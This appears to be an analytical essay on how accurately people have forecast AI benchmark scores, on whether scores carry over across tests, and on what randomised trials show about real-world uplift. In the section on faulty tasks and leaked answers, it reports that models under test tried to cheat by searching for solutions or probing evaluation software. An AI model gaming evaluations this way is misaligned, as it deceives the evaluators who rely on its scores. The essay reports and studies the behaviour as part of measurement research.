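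The median forecast of public concern was far less accurate than a forecast of "no change". The skill score is even lower, at −6.9, if the starting value is 0.45%, the average over a longer period of 2024. These scores exaggerate the failure, because the share barely moved and "no change" was therefore almost exactly right. In a poll of 1,000 people, 0.625% is about six respondents. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters chose a round number like 1% or 2%.

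Epoch AI concludes that respondents were mostly right about benchmark scores and had mixed results on risks and real-world effects. The skill scores only partly support this. The revenue forecast, measured in logarithms, has a higher skill score than the Cybench forecast. It also scores higher than the SWE-bench Verified forecast, unless the outdated 55% is used as the starting value for SWE-bench Verified. Skill scores on different scales are only roughly comparable, but it is hard to call the revenue forecast a failure and the Cybench forecast a success.

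The ranges people gave fit Epoch AI's summary better. Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. An average of 81% of these ranges contained the outcome across the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue.

Still, the survey included only two real-world quantities. Revenue was much higher than respondents expected, and public concern was much lower. Two errors in opposite directions are too little evidence to conclude that people generally forecast real-world effects badly.

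### Earlier contests

Older recorded forecasts come from people who were less optimistic about AI progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be each June from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had released.

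*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it rose to 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Scores on a video benchmark also rose somewhat faster than forecast, while robustness to images altered to fool a model improved somewhat more slowly.

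The MATH forecast has a skill of only 0.13, but that score depends on the exact day the question closed, 30 June 2022. The 50.3% result came out that day, and the previous record was about 7%, so the 12.7% forecast would have been an overestimate if the deadline had been a day earlier. The longer-range forecast doesn't depend on a single day. In 2021 the forecasters expected a score just above 50% by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high, and models reached it three years early.

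In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of the June 2023 MATH and MMLU scores, along with his reasoning. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that most of the likely sources of improvement he had listed for MATH did appear. But he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data, and that the next model to set the record might have less specialised training in mathematics than the last one.

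Checking the reasons like this is the best available way to find out why a person's forecast worked, but it is imprecise. Steinhardt had to estimate how much each change contributed to the 18-point gain.

Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU that year, this time by predicting too low a score. At one point their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two already published methods would give about 74.2%.

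A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 people, some of them experts in a relevant field and others superforecasters, generalists with strong track records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that have been settled so far. These are the probabilities the two groups had given to what actually happened in AI:

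| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, individual forecasters did not beat either a forecast of no change or a simple trend line. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend line.

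The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about long-term risks. A good record of forecasting near-term benchmark scores is therefore little help in choosing whom to believe about longer-term outcomes.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, separates the errors by type of question. On the 69 settled questions, the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but that error could be chance. The errors cancelled out when all the questions were pooled, so the crowd looked unbiased. Prieto warns that some of the measures were poor proxies, such as one that tracked supercomputers used mostly for numerical simulations, which have little to do with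 AI.

### A hard coding benchmark

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030 soon afterwards.

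However, the benchmark is very small. It had 15 problems, according to a reader who commented on the institute's post, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the question was asked, the top four models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. The 14% forecast amounts to about two problems, so it was about three too low. The standard error of a 33% score on 15 problems is around 12 percentage points. The problems also change over time, so a later set might be harder, but the institute says it will count the 2026 outcome as at least 33%.

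The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups on the panel raised, over the nine months to spring 2026, their expectations of AI's impact.

### Grading AI 2027

People who expect very fast progress have erred in the other direction. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

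For each quantity, the group estimated the pace of progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 50% means half as fast. The overall figure, averaged over categories of prediction, was about 65%. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on pace. The group argues that computing power matters less for tracking AI progress than its number of predictions suggests. This argument is reasonable, but the 65% figure depends on it.

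The scenario's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. It forecast that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached 74.5%. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points, and the scenario missed by 10.5, which gives it a skill of −3.2. The scenario did well on revenue, forecasting $18 billion for OpenAI, which achieved about $20 billion. OpenAI's valuation was several months behind the scenario when the group graded it. In a later reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that valuation was about on track and revenue was further ahead.

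Another low grade came from a wrong starting value. The scenario included an estimate of how much AI was speeding up the software side of AI research. After a later METR trial found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate for early 2025. It told a commenter that its estimate for late 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Progress measured from the original estimate was almost zero, even if the true speed-up had grown during the year.

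The group had recorded two forecasts for METR's time horizon. The horizon at 80% success was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on its published graph, which contained an error. A reader who saw only the graph would conclude that progress was well behind the forecast.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. For the median, she started from METR's long-run trend of a little less than two doublings a year, which gave somewhat under 20 hours, and raised the estimate a bit in case the faster recent growth continued.

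Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra's earlier guess therefore allowed for only one more doubling in the remaining ten months, and she raised it to over 100 hours in a second post on Planned Obsolescence (2026). She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its confidence interval was so wide. She also considered that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and that AI agents elsewhere had written a browser and a compiler.

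The new guess is about two doublings above the old one. It may well be better, but it can't be used to score the old one because it is also a forecast. Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure such a horizon by the end of the year.

Her forecast for Epoch's capability index has needed no such revision so far. She expected the top score to rise from 154 to 169 over the year, continuing the recent pace of about 15.5 points a year. GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 by September. Both forecasts extended a trend, but she relied mostly on the slow trend from 2019 for the time horizon and on the recent trend for the index.

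Cotra also named ten tasks, five that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026 and five with a 20% chance. She reports in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by August AI had clearly done two of the more likely tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had clearly not organised a wedding for 100 guests. She judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

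Scoring early favours that conclusion, because a task can count as done in August but can't count as failed until the end of December. Cotra adds that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

### The direction of the errors

| Forecasters | Benchmark forecasts | Other forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | Too low on three, too high on robustness | None scored here |
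| Metaculus tournament | Too low | Too high on computing power and papers |
| 2022 tournament | Too low | Too high on green technology |
| AI Digest, 2024–25 | Too low on two, too high on one, close on two | Too low on revenue, too high on public concern |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Too high on SWE-bench Verified | Slightly too low on revenue, too early on valuation |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | Too low on LiveCodeBench Pro | Not yet settled |

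Generalists and broad expert panels have mostly forecast benchmark scores that were too low. The SWE-bench forecasts for 2025 were too high, however, so raising every benchmark forecast would have made those worse. Most of the people whose SWE-bench forecasts were too high already expected fast progress.

The AI Digest survey allows a fairer comparison because everyone answered the same questions. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts. They scored slightly worse than the other respondents, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Several AI Futures Project staff ranked near the top but overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

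One year of results can't show which group forecasts better, however many people take part, because all 421 respondents forecast the same outcomes and any surprise in 2025 affected everyone's score. The five benchmarks also aren't independent. A few companies set most of the records, often with the same models and training methods, and Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate closely with the other three.

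By the formula for overlapping forecasts, five errors count as about 1.7 independent ones if their pairwise correlation is 0.5, and 1.2 if it is 0.8. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is probably not close to 1, since the forecasts were too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The same problem affects the 80% intervals. Only 70% of them contained the Cybench result, but this is weak evidence that respondents were overconfident, because all 130 intervals were scored against that one result. Fixing this would take more years of forecasts rather than more respondents, and the organisers opened a new survey for 2026.

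## Whether scores carry over to other models, tests and conditions

Most benchmarks rank models in a fairly similar order. Epoch AI compared results on 15 or 17 benchmarks (its page gives both numbers) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Subject matter made little difference. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

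Much of this correlation arises because newer models do better on nearly everything, so it is less useful than it looks for forecasting results on one benchmark from another. A 2025 model scores higher than a 2019 model on tests of mathematics, programming and reading, even if the tests require different skills. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that a model unusually good at mathematics for its release date will also be unusually good at programming.

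### A narrower range of models

If the correlation between a signal and an outcome is r over the full range of models, then in a narrower group of models it is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of the signal in the narrow group divided by its standard deviation over the full range. A correlation of 0.9 falls to about 0.72 when the spread is half as large, and to about 0.53 when it is 30% as large. At 30%, the signal accounts for only 28% of the variation in the outcome, down from 81%.

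If the outcome's variance is 1, the signal accounts for r² of it and scatter around the trend line accounts for the other 1 − r². Narrowing the signal's range multiplies its part by u² but leaves the scatter unchanged, so scatter makes up a larger share of the remaining variance.

The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line, that the scatter is equally wide all along it, and that the signal alone determines which models are in the narrow group. None of these assumptions holds exactly for benchmarks. Scores flatten near 0 and 100%, and people usually pick models by release date or developer, both of which can affect the outcome as well as the signal. The formula is more useful for judging how large the effect might be than for correcting a particular figure.

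Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any benchmark will rank models that far apart in a similar order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests.

Epoch also points out that few models have scores on both benchmarks in a pair (the minimum was five), and that those models aren't a random sample. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. Individual benchmarks correlate even more closely with Epoch's capability index (the median is 0.90), partly because Epoch calculates the index from those benchmarks.

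The general rise in scores is enough to forecast whether the models of 2028 will beat those of 2026 on a new test, but forecasting which of this autumn's releases will do best on it requires knowing how closely scores on different tests correlate among similar models.

### Removing the release date

In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Zhu of the University of Oxford tried to measure how much of the agreement between benchmarks is due to release date. He used a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026, which has the advantage that one company ran all the tests with one harness. The leaderboard had 421 configurations with enough scores, where a configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. His main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

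Zhu used factor analysis, which resembles the principal component analysis in earlier studies but separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one. When he extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. Release date predicted models' scores on this factor with an R² of 0.505.

He then removed the linear effect of release date from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points (95% interval −5.3 to 32.7), to 59.6%, so the data are consistent with no fall. When he used one configuration per model instead of several, the share fell by 24.1 points.

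Zhu regards the date effect as real, because later models are better. Removing it shows whether a model that is good for its date on one test is also good for its date on another. The average correlation between benchmarks in his data was 0.79. If two benchmarks have that correlation and each has an R² of 0.505 with release date, the correlation between their scores after removing the effect of date is about 0.58. Scores on different benchmarks are therefore probably less correlated among models of the same age, but still substantially so.

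### Predicting one benchmark from eleven others

Four of the twelve benchmarks are meant to resemble paid work. GDPval compares models' answers on professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests models on tasks done from a computer's command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test whether a model can use software tools to complete customers' requests. Zhu asked whether these "economic" benchmarks measure something the others don't.

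He first checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Before the analysis, he decided to keep a factor only if it explained more variation than a factor from random data of the same size normally would. Only one factor did, so by this rule the economic benchmarks were not a separate group. That factor explained as much variation as 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks, while the next explained less than one benchmark's worth.

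Next he hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven.

| Information used for the prediction | R² on economic benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 0.459 |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 0.771 |
| Three factors from the other eleven | 0.808 |

The average of a model's other benchmark scores predicts its score on a given benchmark much better than its release timing and size do, with about 58% less squared error. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by a further 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about 16%.

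The three factors also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better than the average did. A single average therefore leaves out information about performance across the whole set of tests, not just on those that resemble work.

This gain appeared with two linear prediction methods but reversed with two based on decision trees, where using three factors raised the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods were generally less accurate, and 96 configurations are few for such flexible methods, so it makes sense to give the linear results more weight. However, Zhu hadn't specified in the plan which method would decide the question.

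His test also doesn't show whether the relation will hold for later models. He divided the configurations into five groups and predicted each group from the other four, without ordering them by date, so later models could help predict earlier ones. All the scores come from one leaderboard on one day. The result is still good evidence that scores carry over from one test to another among existing models.

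Zhu's analysis also does not show that academic benchmarks can predict economic ones, because when he hid GDPval, the eleven remaining benchmarks still included the other three economic ones. He acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a harder test.

### Model size in place of release date

Ryan Kearns had earlier found a similar pattern among open models in his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He used 4,395 models with under one billion to over 140 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks.

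One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and model size predicted that factor with an R² of 0.474. The average rank correlation between the tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size from each score. This is a larger and more direct test than Zhu's of how much agreement disappears when models are made comparable, but it uses older and mostly weaker models. Zhu couldn't make the same adjustment because the leading companies mostly keep their models' sizes secret.

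The figures of 72% and 74.5% also depend on the scale of the scores, so they confirm each other less than they seem to. When Kearns put scores on a log-odds scale, the largest factor's share fell to 41%, whether or not his model included size. When Zhu made a similar change, the share rose to 91.8%. Zhu admits that he misread the fall to 41% as the effect of correcting for size and used it to set one of his thresholds. The share explained by "general ability" is therefore not a stable property of AI models that a forecaster can reuse.

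Kearns also tested predictions on tasks he had left out. For each task, he fitted the relation to the lowest 80% of scores and predicted the top 20%. His model, which combines latent factors with size, had an average squared error of 1.16 on the log-odds scale, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone.

Both methods that used other scores predicted far better than model size did. The difference between those two methods could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and one of the 19 tasks accounts for about 70% of it. Predicting the strongest results from weaker ones is somewhat closer to forecasting than Zhu's test is, but the strongest models aren't necessarily the newest, which is also a limitation of the holdout that Ruan and colleagues used.

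### Rankings that survive a new dataset

A model's rank among other models may carry over to a new dataset even when its score doesn't. The best evidence comes from image recognition. In 2012, a neural network's easy win on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, started what Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls a "deep learning revolution".

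Researchers later collected new test images for ImageNet and retested old models on them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that the 13 best models on the original test lost 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points on one version of the new test, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. Their scores were so close that even those moves may have been noise.

A more demanding test used ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matched ImageNet only in size. Its makers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt reports in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt argues that accuracy figures don't carry over, even between similar datasets, and that rankings are therefore the main scientific product of benchmarks.

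The ImageNot researchers gave every design the same training data. Companies train their language models on different data, and the models' rankings often conflict between benchmarks, even benchmarks for similar skills. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to make the comparison more equal. For each of 24 benchmarks, they gave 61 models the same extra training for that benchmark before testing them.

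According to Paper Notes' summary of *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, giving models extra training before testing them raised the average agreement between benchmarks' rankings from 0.52 to 0.76. The measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put about 24% of pairs in opposite orders before the extra training and 12% after it. Within a single family of models, agreement became almost perfect.

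The extra training requires a set of practice tasks, which many benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes an alternative that doesn't need one. Model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, differed when the researchers tested the models as released, but became much more alike after they applied this method. Rankings that already agreed stayed the same.

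These results suggest that much of the conflict between benchmarks comes from unequal preparation rather than different underlying abilities. But forecasters usually want to predict what a released model will score, while Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt rank models by their scores after further training. Outsiders often can't give a closed model that training.

Even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't determine how fast models are improving. Zhu gives an example from his other work, a price index for AI services that uses benchmark scores to adjust for quality. Removing benchmarks with suspected contamination left the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. Someone forecasting prices would therefore need to account for contamination that they could ignore when choosing between models.

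### Saturation

When several models approach the highest achievable score on a benchmark, small differences between them become hard to separate from noise. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks. They compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. S is 1 when the scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to SE. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated when S is at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold.

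The count depends heavily on how they estimated the noise. A few of the benchmarks are enormous, so to stop size from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself. A benchmark with 500 tasks is therefore treated as if it had about 22. If the best model scores 90% on it and the fifth best scores 85%, their formula gives an S of about 0.77, which they class as highly saturated. If they had used the full 500 in the formula, S would be about 0.003, which they would class as very low.

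The study's own checks show the same sensitivity. It sorts benchmarks into five categories, and only 18.3% stayed in the same category when the full number of items was used. But the order from least to most saturated hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore more reliable for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those released in the past two years, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks with hidden test questions were no less saturated than public ones, though only eight of the 60 were private, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula depends on the standard error, which is smaller when a benchmark has more questions.

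Akhtar and colleagues treat the best observed score as the ceiling, so their index can also be high when the leading models are all stuck at a low score, such as 30%. They call this stagnation and note that a new kind of model can end it, as reasoning models have done on some tests. Stagnation is the more dangerous of the two for a forecaster, because scores that have been flat can suddenly start rising quickly.

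### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a benchmark that stopped reliably measuring the skill it tests. OpenAI audited it and found faults in most of the hard tasks it examined, along with signs that models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, the company withdrew that recommendation on 8 July 2026 after finding that roughly 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

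The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in the preceding eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, which raises the same doubt as the highest scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some tests may also have been lax enough to accept bad solutions.

Faulty tasks and leaked answers change how well a benchmark measures programming skill over time, but in different ways. The faulty tasks are there from the start, but they matter more as models solve the sound tasks and only the faulty ones remain. Leaks tend to increase as the benchmark ages, because copies of its questions and solutions spread across the web and into later training data.

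Answers can also leak during the test, because a model with web access may find the original dataset or a page that discusses it. According to Notes from the Circus, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the evaluation software. A later model that is better at this may score higher without being any better at the intended task.

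### Training towards the test

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on material similar to the test, without using any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from contamination and don't consider it cheating. For example, a developer who wants a model to be good at school mathematics has a legitimate reason to train it on the subject.

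*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a large-scale method for selecting training documents that resemble benchmark questions. The researchers convert the questions and a sample of documents into lists of numbers that represent their content. They rate each sampled document by its similarity to the questions, then train a classifier to estimate that rating for billions of other documents. A developer can then train a model on the documents with the highest ratings.

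Even the top documents were only moderately similar to the closest benchmark question, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 is the maximum. A search for copied questions would therefore miss this kind of preparation. Such preparation may also make the model better at the task, so its effect on scores is harder to interpret than that of a leak. The model may not be equally capable on work its developer didn't target.

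Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that differences in task-related training may explain why one family of models seems better than another. They also examined emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain scale. After they gave every model the same task-related training, most of the jumps disappeared. Forecasters may therefore have missed some jumps because they didn't predict what developers would train for, though the jumps in published scores were real.

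### Selective reporting

Developers also choose which results to release. Kearns cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who showed that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard later renamed LMArena.

Publishing only the best of several results can raise a model's rating even if the versions tested are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, each measured with an independent random error of ten rating points. If it publishes only the highest rating, that rating will be about 15 points too high on average. A rival that tests and publishes one version has no such advantage. Counting the leaderboard's votes more carefully would not remove this bias, because it comes from selecting which rating to publish.

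Kearns's data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose operators made every submitted model's results public and permanent. Developers therefore can't hide a bad result after submission, but they can still test many versions privately and submit one.

Missing results also make it harder to study whether scores carry over. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, 513 configurations had a score on the science test GPQA Diamond, but only 117 had one on GDPval. A correlation between the two covers only the models that someone chose to run on both, which were mostly recent and strong.

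### Changing the harness

Changing the harness can affect a benchmark score more than switching to a newer model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's comparisons of different scaffolds. A scaffold is the part of the harness that gives a model tools and controls its steps. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The record on that benchmark rose by only six points between August and November 2025.

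The gap was larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of earlier steps. The foundation uses the lower score to compare the model with others. If a forecaster plotted the higher score after earlier standard ones, 37 points of the apparent progress would come from the change in software.

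Scores on even simple question-and-answer tests depend on how the model is run. According to The Decoder, the same model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond depending on the settings. The company that hosts the model matters even more. GLM-4.6, an open model, scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others, because of errors such as cut-off answers and wrongly transmitted settings. These errors tended to affect newer models more than established ones, so the first scores after a release may be too low.

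Sometimes testers can't run the whole test. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. If a model solves 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

### Which way each effect pushes a forecast

A forecast of next year's score and a judgement about ability can be wrong in opposite directions. For example, when models are close to the highest possible score on a test, extending a straight line through past scores will overestimate the next one, but the small gains that follow will make models seem to be improving more slowly than they are.

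| Effect | Forecast of later scores | Ability judged from the score |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Too high if the line ignores the ceiling | Gains look too small |
| Faulty tests that reject correct work | Too high near the top | Too low |
| Leaked answers | Too low if leaks increase after the forecast | Too high |
| Training towards the test | Too low if targeting increases after the forecast | Too high for tasks outside the target |
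| Publishing only the best results | Too low if the practice spreads, too high if it stops | Too high |
| A better harness | Too low if the change comes after the forecast, too high if it comes before and inflates the trend | Too high if the model gets credit for the harness |

A bias that changes over time distorts forecasts more than a constant one, and a single change can move a forecast date by years. Suppose a model scores 60% and its successor scores 80% a year later, using a new scaffold that would have raised the older model's score to 70%. Half of the apparent gain then comes from the scaffold.

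An S-curve through 60% and 80% reaches 95% about 19 months after the second score, while one through the comparable scores, 70% and 80%, takes about 35 months. Twelve months after the second score, the two forecasts are only four points apart, at 91% and 87%, so a forecaster who checked the prediction then might not notice the mistake.

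## Comparing scores with work, adoption and revenue

A forecaster who predicts next year's scores correctly still has to work out what they mean outside the test. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign access to AI by chance so that other differences between the groups tend to cancel out. The trials below compare people who have AI with people who don't. Because none of them compares a higher-scoring model with a lower-scoring one, they can show how useful AI was at one moment but not how much more useful it becomes as scores rise.

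### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

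The tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

According to METR, the best models at the time could complete 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. To turn that into a forecast, suppose a developer always lets the AI try first and does the task by hand if it fails. Then

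change in time = c − q

where q is the share of the work that the AI does acceptably, and c is the time spent prompting, waiting and checking, as a share of the time the work would take by hand. If c is zero and q equals the benchmark score, the developer's time falls by 40 to 52%. If only half of the passing changes are good enough to merge, as METR later found, it falls by 20 to 26%.

| Forecast | Expected change in time | Skill against "no effect" |
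|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score at face value | −40% to −52% | −2.1 to −2.7 |
| Half the benchmark score | −20% to −26% | −1.1 to −1.4 |
| The developers | −24% | −1.3 |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% | −2.0 |
| 34 economics experts | −39% | −2.1 |

All of these forecasts were less accurate than assuming that AI would make no difference. Even the forecast based on half the score, which nobody could have justified in early 2025, had the wrong sign.

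That forecast would fit the result only if c were 39 to 45% of the time by hand. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of some of the tasks and found that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. Prompting took more time, but the total probably doesn't reach 39%, so the usable share was probably also lower than the benchmark implied. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and developers reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them.

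The estimate comes from a small sample. The raw difference in time was 34% because the coin tosses gave the AI condition slightly harder tasks, and adjusting for difficulty reduced it to 19%. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to small or unfamiliar projects. The task in an earlier trial they cite was much more like a benchmark. Programmers wrote a basic web server that had to pass tests they could see, and those with AI finished 56% faster.

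### The follow-up trial

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%), and the new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers left out the work that AI helps with most. Between 30 and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others declined to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed.

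If developers hold back the tasks AI helps with most, an experiment can greatly understate the time saved. Suppose AI would halve the time for 30% of a developer's work and cut the time for the other 70% by 5%. The true saving is 18.5%, but if the developer submits only tasks from the other 70%, the measured saving is 5%.

The first trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes not wanting to submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. An outside reanalysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), filled in the missing tasks and developers using assumptions chosen to favor large gains. The result was a speedup of about 20%, which its author doesn't offer as a best guess.

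By the time of the second trial, the record on SWE-bench Verified had risen to between 75 and 81%. The benchmark score and the measured benefit of AI had therefore both risen, as someone forecasting from scores would expect. But this compares only two periods, and the developers, their pay and their choice of tasks changed along with the models.

### Novices in a laboratory

A similar comparison in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), followed 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks in mid-2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only.

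The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it (p = 0.059). The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pools the evidence from all the tasks. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

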